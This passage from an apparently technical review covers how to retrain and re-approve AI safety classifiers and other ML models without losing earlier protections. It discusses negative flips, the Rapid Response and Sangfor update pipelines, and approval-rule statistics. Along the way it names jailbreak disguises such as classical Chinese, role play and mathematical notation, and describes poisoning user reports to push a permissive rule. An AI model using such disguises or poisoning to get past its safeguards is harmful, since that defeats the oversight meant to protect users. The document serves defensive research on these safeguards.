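Deep networks are hard to certify in this way because small weight ranges compound across layers. Suppose a signal passes through ten layers, each multiplying it by a weight between 0.9 and 1.1. The result can be between 0.35 and 2.59 times the original. The verifier's bounds are wider still because it treats values that depend on the same weights as independent. The search may leave the early layers almost frozen, since changes to them pass through the most layers.

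The most relevant experiment therefore trains only a linear layer. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues froze five existing models that turn text into vectors, including ones from OpenAI, Alibaba and Voyage. On top of each, they trained a linear layer to recognise hate speech in Jigsaw, a dataset of online comments, and computed boxes for the layer's weights. They then updated each classifier on five other datasets: Twitter Hate Speech, Civil Comments, Hatemoji (which covers hate expressed with emoji), SBIC and HateCheck.

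For each update, they plotted the accuracy on Jigsaw before and after, and the certified minimum for any classifier in the box, but they gave no table of these values. They report that the boxes often guaranteed that a substantial share of the original accuracy would remain. Accuracy on the new dataset was sometimes slightly lower because of the constraint, and sometimes equal to or above a baseline.

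That baseline came from only one of the five embedding models, M2-BERT. A classifier using another model's vectors could beat it because those vectors are better, even if the box makes the classifier worse. The comparison therefore can't isolate how much the constraint reduces performance.

The certificates cover balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on hateful comments and the accuracy on harmless ones. A guarantee of 80% would therefore allow a classifier that gets every harmless comment right but misses 40% of the hateful ones. The operator of a safety classifier would rather certify the miss rate separately, on a sample of only harmful prompts.

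The guarantee on Jigsaw also applies only to comments drawn from the same distribution as the Jigsaw examples. For instance, the updated classifier has no certified accuracy on Hatemoji unless the operator computes another box for that dataset.

### Checking every dangerous state

When an environment has few enough states to list, an operator doesn't need to rely on a sample. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies the same kind of box to reinforcement learning. It assumes a finite number of states and actions, and a function that marks every action that could lead directly to an unsafe state. The program lists all the states with at least one marked action and searches for a box of weights in which every policy chooses a safe action in each of those states. Because the list is complete, the guarantee has no sampling error.

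The search again needs a smooth measure, so it uses the total probability that the policy gives to safe actions. If a state has m safe actions and their total probability is above m/(m + 1), at least one of them has a probability above 1/(m + 1), while the unsafe actions together have less than 1/(m + 1). The most likely action is therefore safe. For example, with three safe actions out of four, a total above 75% is enough. The proof assumes that the policy always takes its most likely action, because a policy that chose at random could still occasionally pick an unsafe one.

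Anisimov and colleagues tested this on Frozen Lake, a game in which an agent crosses a grid without falling into holes. The agent learned one arrangement of holes, then trained on another. The table shows averages over ten runs. Elastic weight consolidation, a common method, penalises changes to important weights but does not forbid them.

| Training on the new lake | Safe choices in the old lake's dangerous states | Safe journeys across the old lake | Success on the new lake |
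|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A few wrong choices made most journeys unsafe because the agent met the same dangerous states repeatedly. In a second game, where the agent had to collect good apples and avoid poisoned ones, every method produced safe journeys on the old task. Without the box, however, the policies chose unsafe actions in 7% of the dangerous states on average. They presumably never reached those states from the usual starting point, but they could have from a different one.

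The box kept the agent safe on the old task but did not preserve its performance there. In the apple game, the agent's reward on the old task fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as after unrestricted training. The guarantee also limited learning on larger grids. On an 8-by-8 lake, SafeAdapt remained perfectly safe on the old arrangement but did slightly worse on the new one than the methods without a guarantee.

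Anisimov and colleagues also assume that every dangerous state has at least one safe action, which in effect makes the set of safe states controlled invariant from the start. But the car half a metre from a wall has no safe action, so an engineer would first have to compute the controlled invariant set and mark as unsafe any action that could take the car out of it. The certificate covers only the old lake's holes, so the agent could still fall into the new ones unless the operator lists those too.

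## What happens when classifiers in use are retrained on new attacks?

Most classifiers that guard language models are too large for the methods above, so operators typically retrain them on the new attacks and test the result. Retraining can change any verdict, including correct ones. Yan and colleagues drew attention to this problem in image recognition in 2021. Researchers call an input a negative flip if the old version classified it correctly and the new version gets it wrong.

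### Better on average, worse on some attacks

For N test inputs x₁, …, x_N with correct labels y₁, …, y_N,

negative flip rate = (number of i with old(xᵢ) = yᵢ and new(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ) / N.

The positive flip rate is the fraction of inputs that the old classifier got wrong and the updated one gets right, so an update changes the error rate by the negative flip rate minus the positive flip rate.

Suppose version 1 of a classifier misses 100 of 1,000 harmful prompts. Version 2 blocks 60 of those 100 but lets through 30 that version 1 blocked. The miss rate falls from 10% to 7%, but the negative flip rate, the share of all prompts that version 1 classified correctly and version 2 gets wrong, is 3%. An attacker who kept those 30 prompts can now get them past the classifier.

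On harmful inputs, a negative flip is an input that the old classifier blocked and the new one admits, so a tightening never causes one. The negative flip rate on these inputs can't exceed the new classifier's miss rate, because every negative flip is a miss.

An operator can look for negative flips in live traffic without labelling all of it. If the operator runs both versions on the same prompts, a human needs to review only those that version 1 blocks and version 2 admits. Each of these is either a negative flip or a false block that the update has corrected.

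Average robustness to attack can hide flips too. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) compared seven published image classifiers trained to resist small, deliberate alterations. For each pair, they treated one classifier as the replacement for the other. For each of 2,000 test images, an attack program searched for an alteration that would make the classifier wrong, changing each colour value by at most about 3% of its range.

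Even when the new classifier was more robust on average, the program could successfully attack between 2% and 6% of the images that it had failed to attack before. In one update, the attack's success rate fell from 41.55% to 40.65%, but 6.3% of the images lost their protection, so about 7.2% must have gained it. Some of the losses may not be real, because the program's earlier failure to find an alteration doesn't prove that none existed.

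### Training to keep old verdicts

Yan and colleagues' remedy, positive-congruent training, adds a penalty to the training objective based on the squared difference between the old and new models' outputs. The penalty gives extra weight to examples that the old model classified correctly. This discourages the new model from changing those classifications but does not prevent it from doing so.

Angioni and colleagues tested this penalty on ten updates in which the new classifier was better on average but had many flips under attack. They also tried two versions that apply the penalty to altered images during training. The simpler one copies the old model's outputs everywhere. Their proposed version copies them only where the old model withstood the attack, and otherwise stays close to the more robust new model. The table shows averages of their results.

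| Update method | Flips on ordinary images | Flips under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the model | 2.9% | 4.9% |
| Penalty on ordinary images | 1.3% | 16.0% |
| Penalty on altered images | 1.7% | 7.1% |
| Proposed method | 1.9% | 4.7% |

The original penalty more than halved flips on ordinary images but tripled flips under attack, because training on ordinary images had removed much of the new model's robustness. A test on ordinary images alone would have shown only the improvement. The proposed method avoided this loss of robustness but barely reduced flips under attack.

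Angioni and colleagues also prove that training can limit flips without slowing learning. As the number n of training examples grows, the error rate on inputs the old model got right approaches the chosen limit, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The proof assumes that training finds the best permitted model and that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples. Attackers have no reason to keep to that distribution, and Angioni and colleagues describe their method as mitigating flips, not preventing them.

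Malware detectors face a problem closer to that of safety classifiers, because criminals reuse old malware with small changes. In *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025) simulated regular updates on two collections of Android apps, ELSA and TESSERACT. They sorted the apps by date into three-month periods, updated a small neural network after each period, and compared each new version with the previous one on test apps from that period and all earlier ones. The table shows the average share of malware each detector caught, and the share of all malware it lost through negative flips at each update.

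| Training data and method | ELSA: caught | ELSA: lost | TESSERACT: caught | TESSERACT: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New apps only | 84.0% | 3.17% | 84.9% | 2.92% |
| New apps, with the penalty | 83.7% | 1.05% | 81.3% | 1.75% |
| All apps so far | 87.1% | 1.16% | 92.3% | 0.54% |

On TESSERACT, the penalty reduced negative flips but raised the overall miss rate from 15.1% to 18.7%. A detector that never flags anything has no negative flips on malware, so the flip rate means little without the miss rate.

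Training on all the apps seen so far caught the most malware but still left some flips. Ghiani and colleagues also tested five established methods for learning from new data without keeping all the old data. On ELSA, classifiers updated with these methods stopped catching 1.5% to 3.5% of the malware at each update, and up to 6.4% with a simpler linear model. Adding the penalty usually cut these losses by at least half.

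Antivirus companies can't easily retrain on everything, since one testing institute sees about 450,000 new malware samples a day. The operator of a safety classifier who adds a few thousand training prompts for each new attack can keep them all in the training set.

### Learning from one example

The attack keeps working while the operator collects those prompts. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how few real examples a defence needs. They gave the defence a handful of successful attacks from each of six known strategies. A language model then wrote 1,000 variations per strategy that imitated an example's style but asked for other kinds of harmful content.

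The best of five defences fine-tuned Llama Guard 2, a classifier that reads prompts, on these variations and on harmless queries. With one real example of each strategy, it cut the success rate of further attacks by an average of 99.6% across three language models. It cut the success rate of unseen variants of the strategies, such as ones that used a different encoding, by 93.6%, so a variant that had worked half the time would then work about 3% of the time.

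A cruder defence used a language model to write text patterns that match the attacks. It also achieved a more than 15-fold reduction on familiar attacks after one example, but did much worse on the unseen variants. Generating more variations of each example helped a great deal. Using a more capable model to write the variations had inconsistent effects across the defences, but substantially helped the fine-tuned classifier.

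All five defences refused more harmless WildChat queries than before. Peng and colleagues call the increase acceptable and report that it was smallest for the fine-tuned classifier. However, they had trained that classifier on WildChat queries and adjusted its threshold to keep the original refusal rate. They acknowledge that its smaller increase is probably due in part to adapting to WildChat, so refusals could rise more on other traffic.

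Few of the familiar attacks succeed after the update, so very few can be negative flips. But the benchmark covers only six attack strategies, and the update could have weakened the classifier against others. Peng and colleagues also assume that the operator can recognise a successful attack afterwards. If nobody notices the attack, the operator has no example to learn from.

### Six updates in three months

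*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar process in commercial use at Sangfor, a Chinese technology company. Sangfor sells a 1.7-billion-parameter classifier that checks requests to its customers' language models and the models' answers. Version 0 went into service on 30 March 2026, and the paper follows six updates between April and June.

Each update starts when Sangfor's security staff confirm that the classifier is failing in a new way. Some failures involve familiar harmful requests disguised with classical Chinese, role play or mathematical notation. Others involve topics the classifier was not trained on, such as advice on gambling. Customers report many of these failures, and a program also looks for them by measuring how far each conversation's vector is from its ten nearest training examples. Staff review any cluster of at least 30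 unusual conversations.

The staff write a description of the failure and supply at least 30 examples. The rest of the round normally runs without them:

1. Several language models write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. Many of the harmless ones share the disguise or the topic of the harmful ones, so the classifier can't succeed by blocking everything that looks similar.
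2. A program checks the labels and then has the current classifier judge each example eight times. It keeps every example that the classifier got wrong at least once or was unsure about, and a sample of the easier ones.
3. A fresh copy of the base language model trains on the data from this and all earlier rounds.
4. The program tests the new version and decides whether to release it.

The sample of easy examples matters because the current classifier's mistakes are often mostly of one kind. Version 0 caught only 43% of the harmful gambling prompts, so most of the hard gambling examples were harmful. It wrongly blocked 67% of the harmless role-play prompts, so most of the hard role-play examples were harmless. Training on only the hard examples would teach the new version to block too many gambling prompts and too few role-play prompts. The program therefore keeps more easy examples of the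 kind the classifier already handles well, which for gambling are the harmless prompts. When Ming and colleagues kept more of the easy harmful gambling prompts instead, the false-block rate was 8.0% instead of 1.5%.

Because each round of retraining starts from the base model, staff can discard a failed round without it affecting the next. One equation in the paper shows training starting from the deployed version, but the description of the training specifies the base model.

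### The rule for release

The program decides using the F1 score, which combines misses and false blocks:

F1 = 100 × 2C / (2C + M + B),

where C is the number of harmful inputs that the classifier catches, M is the number it misses, and B is the number of harmless inputs it blocks. A perfect classifier scores 100.

If the new version scores below 90 on the new threat, the program generates more training data and tries again. It releases the version if the score is at least 95 and no earlier threat's score has fallen by more than 5 points since the last version. Otherwise, the version undergoes corrective reinforcement learning, which penalises misses more heavily than false blocks, and is tested again. After two failures, staff take over.

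A round took about 16 hours, including two hours of staff time, or 24 hours with the corrective stage. The same work had previously taken staff 40 to 90 hours. In the first two months, 15 new threats required an update, and the system resolved 14 of them. The other was an attack in a language with little training data, and the system passed it to staff after failing twice.

The table shows the scores for six of the threats. Bold marks the threats that a version had trained on.

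| Version | Classical Chinese | False territorial claims | Dangerous safety advice | Gambling | Role play | Mathematical notation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.68 | 21.56 | 60.96 | 52.42 | 84.13 | 57.95 |
| 1 | **96.65** | 24.62 | 71.29 | 58.05 | 86.82 | 57.40 |
| 2 | **96.11** | **98.98** | 70.00 | 55.46 | 84.77 | 62.85 |
| 3 | **95.56** | **98.85** | **99.21** | 59.97 | 87.05 | 64.69 |
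| 4 | **95.23** | **99.36** | **99.61** | **98.61** | 87.33 | 66.61 |
| 5 | **96.41** | **98.99** | **99.21** | **99.03** | **98.44** | 68.67 |
| 6 | **96.24** | **99.12** | **99.22** | **98.20** | **97.87** | **97.00** |

Every update raised the score on the threat it targeted above 95, and scores on earlier threats hardly fell. On six public benchmarks of general safety, version 6 scored between 0.2 points lower and 3 points higher than version 0. Ming and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the updates on three other base models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

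Ming and colleagues also compared their system with AdaptiveGuard, a 2025 system that retrains a classifier when a detector flags prompts as unlike its training data. AdaptiveGuard scored between 86 and 95 on four of the threats. It scored 19 on false territorial claims and 70 on dangerous safety advice, which look like ordinary text and which the detector never flagged. Ming and colleagues ran this comparison themselves, so it is weaker evidence than an independent test.

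### What the rule does not watch

The release rule doesn't limit the miss rate separately. A classifier with no false blocks can score 95 while missing 9.5% of harmful inputs. Version 4 scored 99.36 on false territorial claims. If all of its errors were misses, it missed 26 of 2,034 harmful test cases, and the 5-point drop that the rule allows would raise that to about 217. The limit also resets at each release, so small losses could add up over many approvals.

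The rule doesn't count negative flips either. Ming and colleagues don't report them, but their results on two published attacks show that flips occurred. They reproduced 500 harmful prompts for each attack, one using classical Chinese and the other symbolic logic. Since these sets contain no harmless prompts, the F1 score determines the number of misses:

M = 500 × (200 − 2·F1) / (200 − F1).

| Version | Misses in classical Chinese | Misses in symbolic logic |
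|---|---|---|
| 0 | 201 | 222 |
| 1 | 57 | 179 |
| 2 | 77 | 226 |
| 3 | 26 | 202 |
| 4 | 51 | 205 |
| 5 | 65 | 185 |
| 6 | 56 | 71 |

Version 2 missed 47 more of the logic attacks than version 1, so it let through at least 47 that version 1 had blocked. The score fell from 78.20 to 70.80. The rule would not have allowed a drop that large for a threat the system had already learned, but it didn't apply here because the system had not yet learned this one.

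The rise in misses on classical Chinese attacks is more surprising, because every version from 1 onwards had trained on that technique. Misses rose from 26 in version 3 to 65 in version 5. Neither update lowered the score by more than 3 points, so the rule would have allowed both. Over the same two updates, the score on Sangfor's own classical Chinese test rose slightly. Retraining on all the old data therefore maintained the average on one test set without preserving every old detection.

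The corrective stage can also weaken the classifier against threats it hasn't learned yet. At version 5, this stage raised the score on all five learned threats by between 1.4 and 5 points. But on mathematical notation, which the system learned only in the next round, the score fell from 73.19 to 68.67. That was still higher than version 4's score of 66.61, so comparing versions 4 and 5 would not have revealed this drop even if the rule had included mathematical notation.

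Since nobody can test against undiscovered attacks, an operator could keep some known attacks out of training and use them to see how updates affect unfamiliar ones. The operator would have to replace these attacks from time to time, because leaving a known weakness unfixed is dangerous, and once it is fixed, the attack is no longer useful as a test. The six general benchmarks that Ming and colleagues tracked could also help, but the release rule doesn't include them.

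The people who built the system also built most of the tests. Several of them work or have worked at Sangfor, and the six main test sets come from Sangfor's traffic. Judging by the account of the corrective stage, the same scores were used to decide releases and reported as results, which can make a version that passes look slightly better than it is. The test of dangerous safety advice has only 128 harmful cases. Version 3 missed 2 of them, so its true miss rate could be nearly 5% at 95% confidence. Ming and colleagues have published the test sets, so others can run them on their own classifiers.

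### New attackers for each version

Fixed test sets can't measure how well a classifier resists attackers who adapt to it. Anthropic put its successive Constitutional Classifiers through further red-teaming, partly through a bounty programme that paid for successful attacks. Cunningham and colleagues report more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming against the final system. No attack got it to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

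The final system also flagged 0.05% of production traffic, far below the first generation's 0.38%. Cunningham and colleagues measured the lower figure in a shadow deployment, in which the classifier judges real traffic without blocking anything. This let them estimate the refusal rate before the system refused any customer's request.

Red-teaming results depend heavily on who does the searching. Participants in the bounty programme found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries to an intermediate version with two stages. That is almost exactly the rate for the single exchange classifier before it, although participants found each vulnerability faster on average. No participant found an attack that made the model answer all eight questions in full detail, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, attacks that work on most questions in a domain, after substantial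 effort and with automated tools.

Anthropic also changed the bounty payments and the target questions between these versions, so a difference in the results could come from the classifier, the incentives or the questions.

New attackers are also likely to miss negative flips, because they have little reason to retry attacks that an earlier version stopped. Replaying a stored collection of past attacks would find these flips. When Cunningham and colleagues built the two-stage version, they used their stored attacks to choose a threshold at which the first stage flags the vast majority of them. The first stage is therefore less likely to let old attacks through, but the collection can no longer serve as an independent test of that stage.

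### Learning from users' reports

Ordinary users also find mistakes, but they report few of them, and some of their reports are wrong. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to use these reports without retraining the classifier. A language model turns them into written rules, for example that people in confidential jobs may share public information. When a new case resembles the ones behind a rule, the classifier receives that rule in its prompt.

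To avoid relying on a rule too early, the system counts the cases that support it, s, and those that contradict it, c, and calculates a cautious estimate of its accuracy, the lower δ-quantile of a Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) distribution. With δ = 5% and no contradicting cases, the estimate is 22% for a rule with one supporting case and 87% for a rule with 20. The system gives the classifier a general rule only if this estimate is above a threshold, which can be stricter for rules that allow things than for rules that refuse them. Where similar cases have different correct verdicts, the system writes narrower rules, which don't have to pass the threshold.

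Kim and colleagues simulated several days of use on two privacy benchmarks and one on harmful requests to AI agents. At the end of each day, the system received corrections for the cases it had judged wrongly. The table shows the average final F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, when some corrections were mislabeled. The rival method also produces general rules but lacks the threshold and the narrower rules.

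| Method | No wrong labels | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Rival method | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

The threshold accounts for much of LiSA's resistance to wrong labels. When 20% of the labels were wrong, the score fell to 0.854 without it. Using a rule's plain accuracy instead of the cautious estimate gave 0.883, because a rule with a single supporting case then appears perfectly accurate.

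The original classifier's weights never change, and the system uses the original verdict when no rule applies to an input, so old guarantees still hold for those inputs. When a rule does apply, the classifier receives it as text and may reach any verdict, and Kim and colleagues state that the threshold doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. An operator who wants to keep an old bound on misses could let the rules add blocks but never remove them, but every reported false block would then stay in place.

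The simulated errors were also random, but an attacker could send many false reports that all support the same permissive rule. Twenty false reports could give that rule the same 87% estimate as twenty honest ones. Ming and colleagues cite this kind of risk as a reason to have Sangfor staff confirm each new threat, even though the rest of the round could start without staff.

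## How can a long series of updates be approved without gradual loss?

If a release rule compares each new version only with the last one, small losses can add up over many updates. Sangfor's rule allows the F1 score on a learned threat to fall by up to 5 points per update, so six approved updates could lower it from 95 to 65. If all the errors were misses, the miss rate would rise from 9.5% to 52%. In practice, Sangfor's scores on learned threats hardly fell.

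Drug regulators have long known this problem, which statisticians call bio-creep. A company can win approval for a drug by showing that it is not worse than an existing one by more than a chosen amount, the non-inferiority margin. If each new drug is compared only with the last one approved this way, the drugs can get gradually worse.

Medical software can have the same problem, and companies can change software much faster than drugs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) historically approved only "locked" algorithms, which stay the same after approval. In 2019 it proposed letting companies release updates without a new review if they followed a procedure that it had approved in advance. The proposal didn't specify what rules such a procedure should use to choose which updates to release. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng,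 Emerson and Simon, 2019) compares several possible rules.

### Acceptable steps, unacceptable total

Their rules use sensitivity, the share of sick patients that the software detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients that it clears. For a safety classifier, these are 100% minus the miss rate and 100% minus the false-block rate. An update is acceptable if neither measure falls by more than the margin and at least one improves.

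ContaCT, a program that looks for blocked vessels in brain scans, had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 89% when the FDA approved it. Suppose the margin is 5 points and an update changes these figures to 84.5% and 90.25%. This is acceptable because the loss in sensitivity is within the margin and specificity has improved. A second update changes them to 85.75% and 87.75%, which is also acceptable because the loss in specificity is within the margin and sensitivity has improved. After both updates, however, both measures are 1.25 points lower than at the start. Eight updates that alternate in this way would lower both by 5 points.

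Comparing every update with the first version limits the total loss but doesn't protect improvements. If a program has improved from 70% to 80% on both measures, an update that scores 71% and 66% would still pass. Feng, Emerson and Simon therefore call an approval bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any previously approved version.

### Twenty chances to be wrong

Tests on a limited number of patients or prompts sometimes pass a bad update by luck. If each test has a 5% chance of passing an unacceptable update, and a developer submits 20 of them, the chance that at least one passes is

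1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%,

assuming that the tests are independent. Sangfor found 15 threats that required an update in two months, so at that pace an operator would reach 20 updates in less than three.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error among the tests. With 20 tests at 0.25% each, the chance of any bad approval is at most 5%, but good updates then find it harder to pass. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* gives a bound that shows how much harder. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) considers pass/fail tests, where only the cases whose result changes affect the comparison:

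net improvement ≥ (2q − 1) · d,

where q is a lower confidence limit on the share of changes that are improvements, and d is one on the share of cases that change. The bound applies if q is above one half.

Suppose an update newly blocks 60 of 1,000 harmful prompts and newly admits 30, a measured improvement of 3 percentage points. At 95% confidence, q is about 56% and d about 7.3%, so the true improvement is at least 0.9 points. At the 99.75% confidence that the correction requires, q is barely above 50% and the guaranteed improvement is almost zero.

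Some statistical bounds are far too loose for small samples. *SGM* (2025), on AI systems that modify themselves, reports an average gain of 2.35 percentage points over 25 paired runs of an image-recognition test. One standard lower bound on that gain was −79.66 points, so an approval rule based on it would reject almost every update.

Checking each change separately is also not enough when earlier decisions affect later evidence. LiSA, for example, turns users' reports into written rules, and the rules it chooses to use influence the reports it receives next. Kim and colleagues therefore say their results support each component in isolation but don't guarantee how the whole adaptive system will behave.

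### A budget for bad approvals

Feng, Emerson and Simon propose two online error rates, which measure errors over a continuing series of decisions. One is the expected number of bad approvals within a recent window, such as the last 15 time steps.

To keep this number below 0.2, their policy gives each proposed update a small share of the 0.2 as its permitted chance of error. If about 15 proposals share it equally, each gets about 1.3%. The policy tests each proposal against every approved version, from oldest to newest, and rejects it at the first failure. Each test can use the full 1.3%, because a bad update is unacceptable compared with at least one approved version and would have to pass that test by luck to be approved.

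Once a proposal leaves the window, its share of the budget becomes available again. A finite window therefore lets the policy keep approving updates, whereas with an infinite one it would eventually use up its budget and approve almost nothing. But the bound covers only the bad approvals within each window, so their total over time can keep growing.

The second error rate allows more bad approvals if the software is also improving. It is the expected number of bad approvals divided by one plus the expected number of new benchmarks, which are approved versions that tested better than the previous benchmark. A similar limit applies to versions wrongly declared benchmarks. If the rate counted all approvals instead of new benchmarks, a developer could lower it by alternating between two versions that are each acceptable compared with the other.

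The table shows average sensitivity in three of their simulations, with a margin of 5 points. Specificity was within about half a point of sensitivity. In the first simulation, each proposed update loses 2.5 points on one measure and gains 1.25 on the other, as in the ContaCT example. In the second, the proposals improve for 15 steps and then alternate between 10 steps of decline and 10 of improvement. In the third, each proposal is 4 points better than the current version on both measures.

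| Policy | Gradual decline: final version | Rise and fall: final version | Large improvements: average over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Approve everything | Useless classifier | 71.1% | 79.0% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| Compare with the latest version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| Limit the number of bad approvals | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
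| Limit bad approvals relative to benchmarks | 77.7% | 79.9% | 75.7% |

Comparing each update with the latest version led to a loss of about 7 points in the first simulation, over an average of only nine approved updates. Comparing with the first version avoided this loss, but in the second simulation it approved 42 updates, many of them during the declines. The two budgeted policies did well in both simulations. In the third, they approved improvements more slowly, so their average sensitivity was about 2 points lower than that of the simpler tests.

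The budgeted policies assume that the patient population stays the same. In another simulation, the population changed so that an update could look better than the current version at one time and worse later. The policy that limited the number of bad approvals ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, while the first version would have ended with 77.3% if it had never been updated. Feng, Emerson and Simon conclude that their policies can't control errors indefinitely without holding back good updates, and suggest that human experts could do a full review every couple of years.

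### When the population changes

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) extends this work to changing populations by letting the software abstain. Each prediction has a loss that depends on how wrong it is, and abstaining has a fixed loss δ. A safety classifier could abstain by sending a prompt to a human reviewer.

The method runs several approval strategies side by side, from approving everything to always abstaining. After each period, it multiplies each strategy's weight by e^(−λ × loss), then rescales the weights so they add up to one. With λ = 1.6, the average value in the simulations, if one strategy's loss is 0.1 higher than another's each period, its weight relative to the other's falls to a fifth of its starting value after ten periods. The software then combines the strategies' recommendations according to their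 weights.

Feng proves that if the population changes gradually enough, the average loss will be at most δ, the loss from always abstaining, plus a chosen margin. In the simulations the margin was 0.6δ, so the guarantee allowed an average loss 60% higher than always abstaining. The guarantee limits the damage from a bad series of updates, but an individual version can still be much worse than the one before.

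In one simulation, whenever repeated statistical tests approved an update, the population changed so that the new version did worse than abstaining. The 12-strategy version of the method learned to abstain more often, and it matched or beat the best fixed strategy in all four simulations.

Feng also tested the method on ten years of intensive-care records, using it to update a model that predicted which patients would die in hospital. A locked model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10, while the method kept the average loss at about 0.08. Approving every update did slightly better, at 0.075, because the updates in these data happened to be good.

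The proof assumes a limit on how much any version's loss can rise from recent periods to the next one. Attackers can push the loss past that limit if they all switch to a new trick at once.

### Marking your own exam

Both methods test on newly collected data, but labelled data are expensive, so operators often reuse what they have. The most obvious mistake is to train a classifier on a red-team finding and then count its success on the same prompt as evidence that the repair works. The classifier may have learned only to recognise that prompt. To test for the wider fault, the operator needs examples of the attack that the classifier was not trained on.

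Test data can also influence a classifier that never trains on them. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) show this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 20,000 cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin toss, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time. They used half of the cases for training and reserved the other half, the holdout, for testing.

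An imaginary analyst looks for attributes that seem to predict the label in the training data, keeps those that also predict it in the holdout data, and combines the 500 strongest into a classifier. This classifier scores over 63% on the holdout, even though its true accuracy is 50%, because the analyst has selected attributes that match the labels in both datasets by chance. An operator who tries many patches and keeps the ones that do well on a fixed test set makes the same mistake.

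Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm called Thresholdout, which answers the analyst's questions while revealing little about the holdout:

1. The analyst asks for a figure, such as a classifier's accuracy.
2. The algorithm calculates it on the training data and on the holdout. If the difference is below a threshold, which varies slightly at random, it returns the training figure.
3. Otherwise, it returns the holdout figure with some random noise and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

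With a threshold of 4 percentage points, the algorithm prevented the false 63% result, but the formal proof requires far more data. Suppose an operator asks 100 questions, fewer than ten of which involve overfitting, and wants every answer to be within 5 points at 95% confidence. With the constants in the proof, the holdout needs about 55 million cases, whereas a hundred separate test sets would give the same precision with about 166,000 cases in total. Dwork and colleagues say the values in the proof aren't meant for direct use, and their experiment worked with a holdout of 10,000.

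### Only pass or fail

An operator can reveal even less by telling developers only whether an update passed. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) study this approach for medical software.

A developer's second update may depend on whether the first one passed, so there are two possible second updates, four possible third ones, and so on, for a total of 2ᵀ − 1 possible updates over T tests. With 15 tests, this is 32,767, so limiting the total chance of a bad approval to 10% leaves about 0.0003% for each possible update.

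Limiting the number of failures makes the correction smaller. Dwork and colleagues describe a version in which the holdout stops returning answers after too many failures. If an operator plans 20 tests but retires the test set after the third failure, the number of possible updates falls from about a million to 1,350, because most sequences of passes and failures can no longer occur.

Feng, Pennello and colleagues reduce the correction for repeated testing in other ways. When an update passes, its share of the permitted error goes to later tests. They also account for the correlation between test results, which arises because successive versions make many of the same mistakes. In their most effective procedure, the developer describes in advance how future updates will probably be made, and the correction is smaller when the actual updates are closer to this plan.

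In one simulation, a developer tried to exploit a test set of 100 cases. The first version was already the best possible, so all 50 proposed updates were unacceptable. Testing each update at the 10% level without a correction led to at least one approval in 75% of runs. On average, the tests indicated that accuracy had improved when it had fallen. All the corrected procedures kept the chance of a bad approval at 10%.

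A second simulation measured how many good updates the procedures approved. A simulated developer kept retraining on new data and could make up to 15 proposals, tested on 800 cases. The standard correction approved an average of two updates. Passing on unused shares raised the average to 4.5, and adding the developer's plan raised it to 5.5. The ranking was the same on intensive-care data, but the differences were smaller.

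These procedures assume that developers learn nothing about the test set except whether each update passed. Sangfor's program uses the actual scores to decide whether to generate more training data or start the corrective stage, which lets much more information about the test set affect the next version.

### Does the old version's record count?

Fresh tests are expensive, so an operator would like to use evidence about the old version to support the new one. The international safety standard IEC 61508 accepts evidence from past use only for an identical system used in identical conditions. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) considers this too strict, because a small change makes old evidence less relevant but rarely worthless. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh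 Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) similarly says that, for developers of self-driving cars, repeating a large road test for every new version seems unaffordable.

Salako and colleagues calculate how much the old evidence supports the new version if an assessor can justify two beliefs. The assessor has confidence θ that the old version's miss rate is at most ε, and confidence φ that the new version is no worse. Many sets of more detailed beliefs are consistent with these two, and the method uses the one that least supports the new version.

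Suppose the old version passes all of its nA tests and the new version passes all of its nB. If their miss rates are a and b, the probability of this is

L(a, b) = (1 − a)^nA · (1 − b)^nB.

The lowest possible confidence that the new version's miss rate is at most p is then G / (G + H + K), where

- G = (φ + θ − 1) · L(ε, ε), for the case where both versions are good
- H = (1 − φ) · L(0, p), for the case where the old version was perfect and the update spoiled it
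- K = (1 − θ) · L(p, p), for the case where both versions are bad.

As in the running example, suppose version 1 has blocked 3,000 random harmful prompts without a miss, and the operator wants to show that version 2 misses at most 0.1%. The assessor is 90% confident, from the way version 1 was built, that its miss rate is at most 0.01%. The formula gives the following results:

| Confidence that version 2 is no worse | Clean tests of version 1 | Clean tests of version 2 | Confidence that version 2 misses at most 0.1% |
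|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3,000 | 0 | 92.0% |
| 95% | 3,000 | 565 | 95.0% |
| 99% | 3,000 | 0 | 97.8% |
| 100% | 3,000 | 0 | 99.3% |
| 95% | 30,000 | 0 | 45.8% |

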